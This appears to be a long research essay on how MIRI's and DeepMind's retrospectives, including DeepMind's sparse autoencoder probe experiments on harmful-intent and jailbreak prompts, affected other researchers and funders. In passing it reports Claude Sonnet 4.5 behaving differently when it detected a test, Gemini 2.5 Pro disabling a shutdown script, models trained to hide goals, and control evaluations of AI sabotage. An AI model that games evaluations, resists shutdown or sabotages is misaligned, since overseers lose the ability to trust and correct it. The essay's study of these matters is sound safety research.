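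In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and become independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this work producing significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it legally part of MIRI with separate funding, but decided against both.

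MIRI praised the team's work and did not say that the team's ideas had turned out to be wrong. A commenter on the forum copy of the newsletter (MIRI, 2024) asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would not support the research that needed the extra time. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it themselves. The staff member personally thought it was good on balance that the work existed. Another group could therefore take up agent foundations without contradicting MIRI's account, especially if it expected powerful AI to arrive later than MIRI did.

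MIRI's budget also reflects the change, though only roughly. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported that its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, when it was reconsidering its strategy and had scaled back its research ambitions. It expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025 and to hire more communications specialists and technical governance researchers.

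### Where the researchers went

Demski lost his job when MIRI closed the team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) attributed this directly to the change of strategy. He had not yet found a grant and asked readers for monthly donations. But he planned to stay in agent foundations, because several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research. He mainly wanted to understand when an AI system would preserve its safety-related properties while modifying itself. This is partly a question of trust, since the system has to rely on a successor whose behaviour it can't predict in detail.

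MIRI's decision therefore changed who paid Demski and how he worked, but not what he studied. He also gave the sort of lesson missing from the 2020 update, which was that secret research gets less feedback than public research. He believed this had slowed MIRI down considerably. He had never been clear about what was supposed to happen if the team found something good enough. Soares had predicted in 2018 that secrecy would speed research up, so a group considering a similar policy would benefit from reading both accounts. Demski planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public.

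Evan Hubinger had left earlier, after three years at MIRI working on aligning systems trained with machine learning. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, Hubinger (2023) wrote that language models were becoming "quite scary" and that he wanted to be closer to the action. He said he had nothing in particular against MIRI and that his views on AI safety had not substantially changed. He also planned to continue theoretical research. His move was fairly clearly a response to language models rather than to MIRI's announcement.

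The loss of the team led to one new organisation. A forum user had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, arguing that agent foundations might be critical and should be ready for a time when AI could help with the research. After talking to the team, the user concluded that it would be better off in its own organisation and started looking for a legal sponsor. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) then applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but received relatively little money.

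People started AFFINE in response to MIRI's announcement that it was closing a team, which needed money and a new home. They wanted to continue the team's work and did not accept MIRI's judgement that it was unlikely to succeed in time. The researchers would have needed the same help if MIRI had closed the team without explaining why, so AFFINE is not an example of MIRI's judgement redirecting research.

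### Who supports agent foundations now

In 2026 AFFINE moved from finding money for former MIRI staff to training new people. Its *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* offered free accommodation and meals near Prague from 28 April to 28 May. Thirty people took part, and Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors. Participants spent much of their time at whiteboards and used an app to find others who could explain a topic to them.

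The organisers gave their reasons in *AFFINE*, a retrospective published a month later. They wrote that funders and training programmes reward quick, easily recognised results, so newcomers choose problems that other people have already defined, and agent foundations mostly lacks such problems. The organisers did not mention MIRI's updates. Even at their own seminar, they found it hard to convince participants that nobody would judge them on output, and halfway through they told everyone to stop focusing on output. In *AFFINE event prep*, on Manifund, AFFINE asks for money towards a second seminar in January and a longer fellowship.

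Kosoy and Appel run a small research group called CORAL, which is developing a mathematical theory of agents that learn. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* put the group's spending over the previous year at about $400,000. The money came from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI, which gave its share directly to Kosoy. Kosoy was asking for money to hire a third researcher, but the appeal raised nothing.

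Newcomers can also enter the subject through MATS, a training programme that pairs them with established researchers. In MATS's *Agent Foundations*, Kosoy mentors a group of projects on the mathematics of learning and agency. A separate charity project, *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, raises money for researchers who take the same approach.

The UK's Alignment Project has also encouraged interest in this work. At the end of its list of problems in complexity theory, UK AISI invites proposals for "moonshots", meaning alternative ways of building advanced AI that would reduce the risk from misaligned systems. Its stated reason is that it is very uncertain whether existing approaches will succeed or keep working as AI systems become more powerful. It recommends a 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy as background reading, along with work by two other researchers. It does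 not mention MIRI's updates, and the recommendation does not show that UK AISI funded Appel and Kosoy.

Agent foundations research has therefore continued after MIRI lost hope, on a small scale and with money from several sources. None of these funders cited the failure of MIRI's project as a reason to fund a different version of it. Kosoy and Appel were already working on infra-Bayesianism before the 2020 update, so their work is better evidence that existing research continued than that anyone responded to the update.

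### Other reasons to turn away from theory

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations mainly because they thought time was short, and other researchers could see the same advances in AI. In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away human-level AI was. The median answer was nine, though one person said 52. Anyone who expected it in about nine years had a reason to prefer work that would produce results sooner, whether or not MIRI had published anything. Short timelines could therefore explain both MIRI's decisions and similar decisions elsewhere.

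AFFINE's organisers see rapid AI progress as a reason to work on theory. They argue that AI systems are becoming much better at well-defined problems, so people will be needed most for finding the right questions. MIRI's leaders drew the opposite conclusion about agent foundations from many of the same developments.

Recruitment is another possible explanation. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argued that most of the field had settled for easy problems. He imagined one newcomer who tries a hard problem for a few months, correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves into governance. Another picks an easier problem, produces visible results and gets more funding. Over time, he argued, the field fills up with people like the second. Wentworth also blamed student groups for recruiting people without enough technical training to start making progress on the hard problems,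 and recommended recruiting physicists instead.

Wentworth did not mention MIRI's updates, although he was explaining the change they might have caused. One reviewer disputed his account, replying that he was wrong about the technical background of people in training programmes and that much of what he criticised was a sensible preference for problems that researchers could make progress on. The reviewer also said that the field was growing every year, including many agent foundations approaches. If so, there may have been no general retreat from agent foundations for MIRI's updates to explain.

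The closest thing to direct testimony is a comment on Wentworth's essay by a researcher whom MIRI had once paid. The researcher wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. The researcher thought this was a mistake, because MIRI had been poorly organised and had given too little attention to earlier work in fields such as learning theory and control theory.

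The comment is valuable because it identifies MIRI's change of view as a cause, but it describes what other people thought and gives no examples. It is also unclear whether the defeat it mentions was the 2020 update, the 2024 strategy or something else. The same researcher separately blamed MIRI's extreme pessimism for reducing people's motivation.

That pessimism also reached readers in other ways. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim". In 2022 he published an essay about dying with dignity, presented as a new MIRI strategy, which Bourgon later called needlessly confusing. Soares wrote another essay, arguing that the larger field was basically not working on a central difficulty. One alignment researcher complained that newcomers who read Yudkowsky came away thinking nobody was doing valuable work. These essays could have put readers off agent foundations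 even if they had never heard of the 2017 directions.

Some readers expected the 2024 strategy to have the same effect. One warned that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" could make people less likely to attempt original theoretical work, and estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find their own approach to the problem. Another predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would dissuade people from technical research. Both readers were predicting how other people would react, and wrote as soon as the strategy appeared.

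Decisions from early 2021 would be the best evidence that the 2020 update had an effect, because they came before most of these essays and before ChatGPT, although GPT-3 was already available. Buck Shlegeris moved from MIRI to Redwood around then. Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris* dates his work there from mid-2021 but gives no reason for the move.

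## Google DeepMind's decision to cut back sparse autoencoder research

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025, it published the experiments behind the decision in a post. MIRI, by contrast, gave up on its 2017 research directions without describing what it had tried. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere publicly disagreed about what DeepMind's experiments meant, but none of them is on record as dropping SAEs because of the post.

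### What researchers hoped SAEs would find

When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is that a model encodes more concepts than it has numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many numbers. Only a few concepts are relevant to any one word, so the list for that word should be a sum of a few directions, each with its own strength.

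An SAE is a small network that tries to recover those directions, which researchers call features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of a small Google model, where each list holds 2,304 numbers. One half of the SAE converts the list *x* into feature strengths. The other half adds the features back together to produce a reconstruction, *x̂*. In the standard design, training minimises

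‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ* × (the sum of the feature strengths).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises heavy use of features, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. Early SAEs on small models had features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, later wrote that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a step towards "enumerative safety". Enumerative safety requires a complete and accurate account of what a model computes, which people could then search for signs of deception. In July 2024 DeepMind released a large, free collection of SAEs for safety researchers elsewhere to use, and announced it in *Gemma Scope* (2024).

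Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against. Researchers therefore mostly competed to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features, without knowing how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful.

### Looking for harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of recognising prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, including those with a jailbreak.

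The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples without identifying concepts. The SAE version worked the same way but could use only a few features. The team expected this restriction to help. If the harmful training prompts happened to be more formal than the harmless ones, for example, an ordinary probe might learn to detect formality. A probe limited to a few features, such as ones for violence or danger, should be less likely to do so.

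The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples, which combined standard sets of harmful requests and harmless instructions, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the harmful test prompts used two jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. Other prompts contained alarming text but were harmless, because the user only asked the model to repeat the text in capital letters or list synonyms for its key words.

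Smith and colleagues scored each probe by how often it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not properly classify even the training examples. With between five and 20 features, the SAE probes did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

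The SAEs had learned from ordinary text rather than conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the probes' performance by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra chat training. The SAEs were apparently discarding information that a probe needs on unfamiliar prompts.

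SAEs did help find a flaw in the data. One of the SAE features that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the published result slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE probes had performed worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. The SAEs may instead have missed or distorted the relevant concepts, in which case better ones might work. The team guessed that both explanations were partly true.

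### A decision with several causes

The team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment". It planned instead to compare different versions of a model, and to study models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It speculated that the field as a whole had invested too much in SAEs, but it did not call them useless or tell other groups to stop. It wanted to see research on their known flaws, and said it might return to SAEs if somebody made progress.

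Smith and colleagues wrote that the harmful-intent results were disheartening but would not have been enough on their own to prompt the cutback. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, made the same point in an exchange on X that Marks copied to the forum. Nanda said that several attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks had failed, including making a model forget dangerous knowledge. SAEs also had known defects, such as missing features and absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to words that have a more specific feature. The few successes seemed niche or contrived to him. He found it awkward to present one experiment alongside a conclusion that rested on many, and said that his team disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent experiment deserved.

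Another group that gave up SAEs because of the harmful-intent test alone would therefore be acting on much less evidence than DeepMind had.

### What the experiment tested

Marks thought the experiment provided little evidence about whether SAEs work. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not perform better on unfamiliar prompts. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He considered this a question about interpretability in general, and had never seen strong reasons to expect that they would.

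He preferred experiments in which a person reads the descriptions of the features and rules some out. He and his colleagues had earlier used SAE features to stop a classifier relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from short biographies, without any data labelled by gender. A linear probe can't do this, because it has to learn from labels.

In a related objection, a reader said that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe that relies on it starts at a disadvantage. The reader added that the model's representation of harmful intent may differ slightly from the definition used by the people who labelled the prompts. An SAE that captured the model's representation exactly would then do worse than a probe that had learned the labellers' definition. The reader suggested predicting something the model does instead, such as whether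 it will refuse a request.

Nanda replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, this counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had scored only slightly worse. Marks gave good reasons not to treat the result as a measure of how well SAEs capture a model's concepts, but the comparison was still relevant to DeepMind's decision about whether SAEs were useful enough to deserve more of its time.

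Marks also accepted part of the wider conclusion. He agreed that poor reconstructions and blurred features were reasons to think less of SAEs, and that anyone who had been counting on enumerative safety probably had "a big update to make". He had lost some confidence in interpretability himself because simple methods kept doing surprisingly well. In one exercise, where researchers had to find a hidden goal that others had trained into a model, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. But that evidence came from his own group, and he said he had never expected SAEs to be exhaustive. The exchange contains no sign that he changed his research plans because of the post.

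Another participant did report changing direction. They had become more pessimistic about interpretability and had moved to evaluations and other uses of model internals. They now did little mechanistic work, which tries to explain how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. However, they dated the change to the initial experiments for "our work", so they were probably one of the post's co-authors and had moved before it appeared. The experiments may well have redirected them, but this is not an example of a published retrospective influencing another group.

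### Earlier doubts, some from the same people

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had reached similar conclusions a little earlier in 2025. It compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. The study tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five ordinary methods improved results when the method that did best on a validation set was chosen for each dataset. With plenty of data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average result got slightly worse. The average result also did not improve when training data were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other.

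SAE probes also often performed poorly when the data changed. One SAE feature scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French.

The study's lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, wrote that they had really wanted SAEs to win, and that promising results had repeatedly misled them until they tried harder to find a strong competing method. For example, SAE probes that used every word of a prompt won on 19.6% of the datasets in one comparison, but on only 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every word.

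This study is not independent of the DeepMind post. Nanda was its senior author, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, one of the post's two lead authors, also worked on it. Smith and colleagues cited it as one of three negative results that supported their decision. Another of the three, on making models forget, also had a co-author from the DeepMind team. Another group that lost interest in SAEs in mid-2025 might have been responding to any of these publications, or to conversations with the few people who worked on several of them.

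Outsiders had raised the main concern a year earlier. In May 2024 Anthropic published a paper on SAEs in one of its commercial models. Stephen Casper had listed ten things the paper might achieve and predicted whether it would achieve each one. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) judged that it had achieved only three of the ten. He praised the experiments and didn't consider SAE research misguided, but he complained that Anthropic had shown hand-picked examples and had not tested whether SAEs could beat other methods at practical tasks. One commenter wanted to use SAE features to flag malicious behaviour, which is close to the use DeepMind later tested, but feared they would miss too much because some passages that were clearly about a feature's topic barely activated it.

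DeepMind's team later thanked Casper, Marks, Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, Jacob Steinhardt and several others for making similar points first and influencing its thinking. The clearest acknowledged influence in this case was therefore from outside critics to DeepMind.

### From SAEs to "pragmatic interpretability"

By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had also given up its larger ambition of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team called on other researchers to join it in a more practical approach, which meant starting from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, finding a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first.

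The team's main example came from Anthropic. Anthropic's tests found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, largely because the model detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. The method needed only one pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work.

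In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded, without needing to look at its activations, that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

DeepMind was also more critical of its own SAE work than it had been in the earlier post. It wrote that it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by trying to improve reconstruction scores, and that it would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, said the team's later tests on such tasks showed that SAEs were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. Simple methods worked better when researchers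 already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

At least one study that DeepMind cited is a partial exception. In it, SAEs seemed better than other methods at spotting personal information, although they did worse than those methods when the data were only in English.

### Groups that carried on

Days later, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defended the goal that DeepMind had given up. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, compared understanding a model's internals to using a proper debugger after years of guessing from printed messages. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of AI is about to break it.

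Gao thought the ambitious approach was making progress. In 2022 researchers had explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only by training new models that were easier to interpret, so the comparison isn't quite fair, as he acknowledged. He also admitted that every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests of understanding he could think of. He listed other promising methods, including a variant of SAEs and Anthropic's circuit tracing, which uses close relatives of SAEs to follow a model's computation step by step.

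One commenter replied that complete understanding was probably impossible because no person could hold that much detail in mind, but the commenter liked most of the research Gao described and wanted the field to keep doing it. Gao had thanked Nanda for comments on a draft, so the two had discussed the subject privately before Gao published.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) was partly a reply to both Nanda and Gao. Its author thought that the pragmatic approach gave too little attention to how models build complex ideas out of simpler ones, and that the ambitious approach was very indirect and might be impossible. The post instead recommended training AI assistants to do the interpreting, and introduced a new method of this kind. The method's developers had almost certainly started work on it before reading DeepMind's post, which came out only two or three weeks earlier.

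The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theory, challenged the ambitious side of the debate with *AlgZoo* (2026), a set of tiny models with between eight and 1,408 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The language models in DeepMind's experiments have billions. ARC said that nobody was close to fully understanding even its tiny models, and argued that ambitious researchers had spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous ones. It released the models "in the wake of" the debate but had already been studying them, so the debate probably affected when and how ARC presented the work rather than what it studied.

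*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew objections from commenters with quite different priorities. One feared that asking for results within ten years would discourage the curiosity behind most scientific breakthroughs, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and had left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. The second commenter called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" but thanked Nanda for being open about it, since "most people pivot quietly." If that is right, some groups may have cut back their SAE work without telling anyone, some perhaps because of DeepMind.

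In its 2025 review, Arb Research listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda and estimated that 30 to 60 people worked on it full time. This shows that the label caught on quickly, but not that anyone changed jobs or projects, because some of the people the review names, such as Marks, were already doing similar work.

DeepMind continued to produce SAEs. Its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, also from December 2025, introduced SAEs and related tools for every layer of all ten models in the Gemma 3 family. The team repeated that fundamental research on SAEs was no longer a priority, but hoped others would find the release useful. It had fine-tuned versions for the chat models, as Smith and colleagues had recommended, and had used a penalty on features that respond too often, similar to one they had tested. Training SAEs is expensive, so releasing them for free may have helped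 other groups continue research that DeepMind had advised the field to scale back.

### SAE research after the post

Nobody seems to have published a count of SAE papers before and after the DeepMind post, so it is unclear whether the number fell or levelled off. A count could also mislead, because the field was growing. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that mechanistic interpretability had expanded from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The number of SAE papers could have risen even as their share of the field's work fell.

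There are some signs that SAE research changed focus. Kantamneni and colleagues listed eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024, many of which aimed at more accurate reconstruction. The later papers that Korznikov and colleagues cite more often examine SAEs' flaws and how to evaluate them. They include a 2026 benchmark with artificial data and a study of how easily small changes to a text can disrupt an SAE's features. Smith and colleagues had recommended this kind of research. But Korznikov and colleagues were writing about evaluation and would naturally cite other work on it. Researchers had also described absorption as early as September 2024, so the change in focus, if there was one, had begun before DeepMind's post.

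Korznikov and colleagues began from the "growing number of negative results" on practical tasks, citing Smith and colleagues as an example. They wanted to know whether the usual tests could distinguish a properly trained SAE from one that had learned very little. First they built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of these features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43%.

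They then trained SAEs on real language models with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, each feature had to stay close to a random starting direction. On average, these SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones:

| Test | Features kept near random directions | Normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions predict when a feature responds | 0.87 | 0.90 |
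| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last test involved, for example, making a model place Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French.

These results are slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear, because each direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for real learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter version in which the directions could not move at all. Its reconstruction score dropped to 0.58, and it scored about 0.6 on changing facts. But it could match a normal SAE at recognising concepts from a single feature, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison. This supports Marks's view that probing is a poor way to judge whether an SAE has found a model's real concepts. Linear probes still outperform SAEs as practical detectors.

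The citation is at most a weak example of another group using DeepMind's post. Korznikov and colleagues cited DeepMind's negative results among several others as part of their motivation, and they traced the underlying problem to the lack of any list of true features. Another group had already shown in January 2025, before DeepMind's post, that SAEs find seemingly meaningful features even in language models with random parameters. The post also did not stop Korznikov and colleagues from working on SAEs, as several of them proposed a new SAE design in September 2025, months after DeepMind had cut back. They described their 2026 findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and offered their partly random SAEs as a minimum standard for future designs to beat.

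## The reasons funders gave

MIRI, Ought and Redwood depended on donors, so a retrospective could have reduced their funding by disappointing funders or increased it by impressing them with its honesty. Redwood and Ought continued to receive money after reporting disappointing results. But none of the funders in the table below cited a retrospective as a reason for a grant, and most gave hardly any reason.

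### How the funders decided

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 although it doubted the value of MIRI's approach and found the work hard to judge. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it gave $3.75 million a year later mainly because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had warmly praised MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it was less worried that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

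Later explanations were much shorter. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million, the largest of these grants. It wrote only that it saw the pros and cons much as before, so readers have to look for its arguments in what it wrote years earlier. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and readers can't tell from the combined figure whether the members disagreed about MIRI's research.

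The published amounts also need careful reading. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists the same grant at $6,243,750. Good Ventures, a foundation, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, so another donor presumably provided the remaining $1.46 million. Good Ventures lists the 2019 grant to MIRI at $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy added money to that grant in November 2019 without giving a reason.

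Similarly, Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists four reasons for the first grant to Ought, in 2018, but only one for the second, which was that Ought's research was relevant to alignment.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly recommends how to spend the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), six recommenders estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and the funders decided how much to rely on each recommender. This method favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about. If five recommenders lost interest in a group after reading its retrospective, but the sixth still thought it would spend another $500,000 very well, the group could get the money, and outsiders would see only the amount.

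The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) put an asterisk next to grants that recommenders publicly objected to. Redwood's grant, the largest in the round for the first half of 2022, had no asterisk. Redwood received it a few months before its retrospective.

The Long-Term Future Fund specialises in individuals and small projects, so it is a less likely source of major grants to these three organisations. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists grants mostly in the tens of thousands of dollars, each with a short description of its purpose. One grant of $80,401, for example, was for continuing research on AI forecasting and strategy.

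The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also makes grants, described its support for Ought slightly more fully in *Ought, Inc* (2023). Ought never published a full retrospective, so the table uses the write-up of its film-review experiment as the dividing line.

| Organisation | Date | Funder | Amount | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | Some value in MIRI, but doubts about its approach |
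| MIRI | October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 over three years | An expert's praise for logical induction; less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| MIRI | February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 over two years | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the amount |
| MIRI | February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 | Same as 2019 |
| | *December 2020* | *MIRI's update* | | |
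| MIRI | Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $341,000, all for AI Impacts | General support of AI Impacts |
| Ought | May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 | Neglected approach; Paul Christiano's enthusiasm; flexible plans; signs of good management |
| Ought | November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years | Relevant to alignment |
| Ought | January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the amount |
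| | *January 2020* | *Ought's film-review write-up* | | |
| Ought | Second half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $542,000 | General support |
| Ought | July 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $358,000 | General support, with a description of Elicit and of supervising AI systems' reasoning |
| Redwood | 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $9,420,000 in four grants | Fits the funder's work on AI risk |
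| Redwood | First half of 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,274,000 | General support |
| Redwood | August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $10,700,000 over 18 months | Fits the funder's work on AI risk |
| | *September 2022* | *Redwood's retrospective* | | |
| Redwood | Next general grant | Open Philanthropy | $5,300,000 | Fits the funder's work on AI risk |
| Redwood | Under the 2025 request for proposals | Good Ventures | $1,100,000 | Work with outside researchers on topics in the request |

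### MIRI

Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI's research well before MIRI's leaders lost hope in the directions they began in 2017. That year, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was still sceptical after considering its technical advisers' opinions. It made the grant anyway because MIRI's work was so unlike other safety research that it had some chance of being extremely valuable. A funder who reasons this way should expect many such grants to fail. MIRI's announcement that its leaders had lost hope would therefore be a reason to expect less from the next grant, but it would not show that this one had been a mistake.

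The research that had impressed the outside expert also belonged to agent foundations, not to the newer programme that MIRI gave up in 2020. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget from 2017, and MIRI planned to spend most of the money on salaries for researchers, engineers and support staff. Open Philanthropy's funding therefore probably paid for both programmes.

MIRI received the $7.7 million ten months before its update, so that grant can't have been a response. The grant also makes MIRI's funding over the next few years hard to interpret. At the end of 2020 MIRI had about $13.4 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly two years, and was not running a formal fundraiser. It didn't much need another large grant in 2021, whatever funders thought of the update.

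The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) named MIRI only as the charity that would receive money for AI Impacts, a separate research project. The fund published a list of grants but not of applicants, so we can't tell whether it turned MIRI down. The same list includes $100,400 for a project called "Jha Agent Foundations Research", through a parallel programme that Tallinn also funded. The list has "TBD" where a reason would go, but the grant shows that at least one funder was still willing to pay for agent foundations three years after MIRI's update.

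### Ought

Open Philanthropy funded Ought in 2018 partly because its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, seemed ready to notice problems and adjust his plans. No other reason in the table comes closer to rewarding candour, but this one was a prediction about how Stuhlmüller would handle problems, made before there were any results to report.

Open Philanthropy also wrote in 2018 that Ought expected to move towards applications over time, depending on how the research went. Ought's later turn to Elicit therefore partly matched a plan that predated the experiments and was not simply a reaction to them.

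Daniel Dewey, who handled the grant, leaned strongly towards renewing it if Ought's research progress impressed Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers, and he gave less weight to other measures of success. Ought's results were mostly discouraging, yet it received $1 million in November 2019 and almost $1.6 million in January 2020, as its experiments were ending. Open Philanthropy still described Ought that January as doing research on factored cognition. Open Philanthropy may have been more impressed by the work than the results would suggest, and it may have made its decision before seeing the film-review write-up, which came out the same month.

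Open Philanthropy lists no later grants to Ought, which could be a sign of disappointment. But Ought had about $3.1 million in reserve at the end of 2020, enough for more than two years. By the time it needed more money, it was mainly building a product, and a funder of alignment research might have considered that less suitable for a grant, whatever it thought of the experiments.

Beth Barnes was one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's six recommenders in the round that gave Ought $542,000. She had worked on debate and commented on Ought's film-review write-up, so she probably understood the weaknesses of factored cognition as well as anyone outside Ought. The fund did not disclose whether she supported the grant, opposed it or stayed out of the decision.

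In 2023 the Future of Life Institute described Ought as a "product-driven research lab." It mentioned Elicit and Ought's argument for supervising how AI systems reach their answers, but not the experiments. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had similarly cited Ought's ideas without citing its results.

### Redwood

Redwood received the most money of the three, and its grants came with the least explanation. Open Philanthropy gave it about $20.1 million before the retrospective and $5.3 million in the next general grant, and gave its reasons in one sentence each time.

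The smaller grant is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was penalizing Redwood. The August 2022 grant came to about $7.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy did not say how long the next one should last. The annual rate fell only if the money had to cover more than about nine months, which seems likely for a general grant. Even if the rate did fall, the reason may be that Redwood needed less money or had raised more elsewhere.

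We also can't learn much about Open Philanthropy by comparing the grants before and after publication, because Open Philanthropy probably heard about the problems early through Holden Karnofsky, who sat on Redwood's board. It may well have known about most of them when it approved the August 2022 grant, the largest of these grants to Redwood. If so, it learned little from publication a month later.

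By 2025 Open Philanthropy had a different reason to value Redwood, which was its work on control evaluations. In these tests, one team makes an AI system attempt sabotage, and another tries to get useful work out of it without letting the sabotage succeed. Open Philanthropy marked them as a favourite topic in the guide to its request for proposals, and recommended a paper by Redwood's researchers as the main introduction to the method. Redwood then received $1.1 million to help outside researchers with projects related to the request. Redwood's candour in 2022 may have helped it keep Open Philanthropy's trust, but the written reason for the grant concerns only the new work.

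### What smaller donors read

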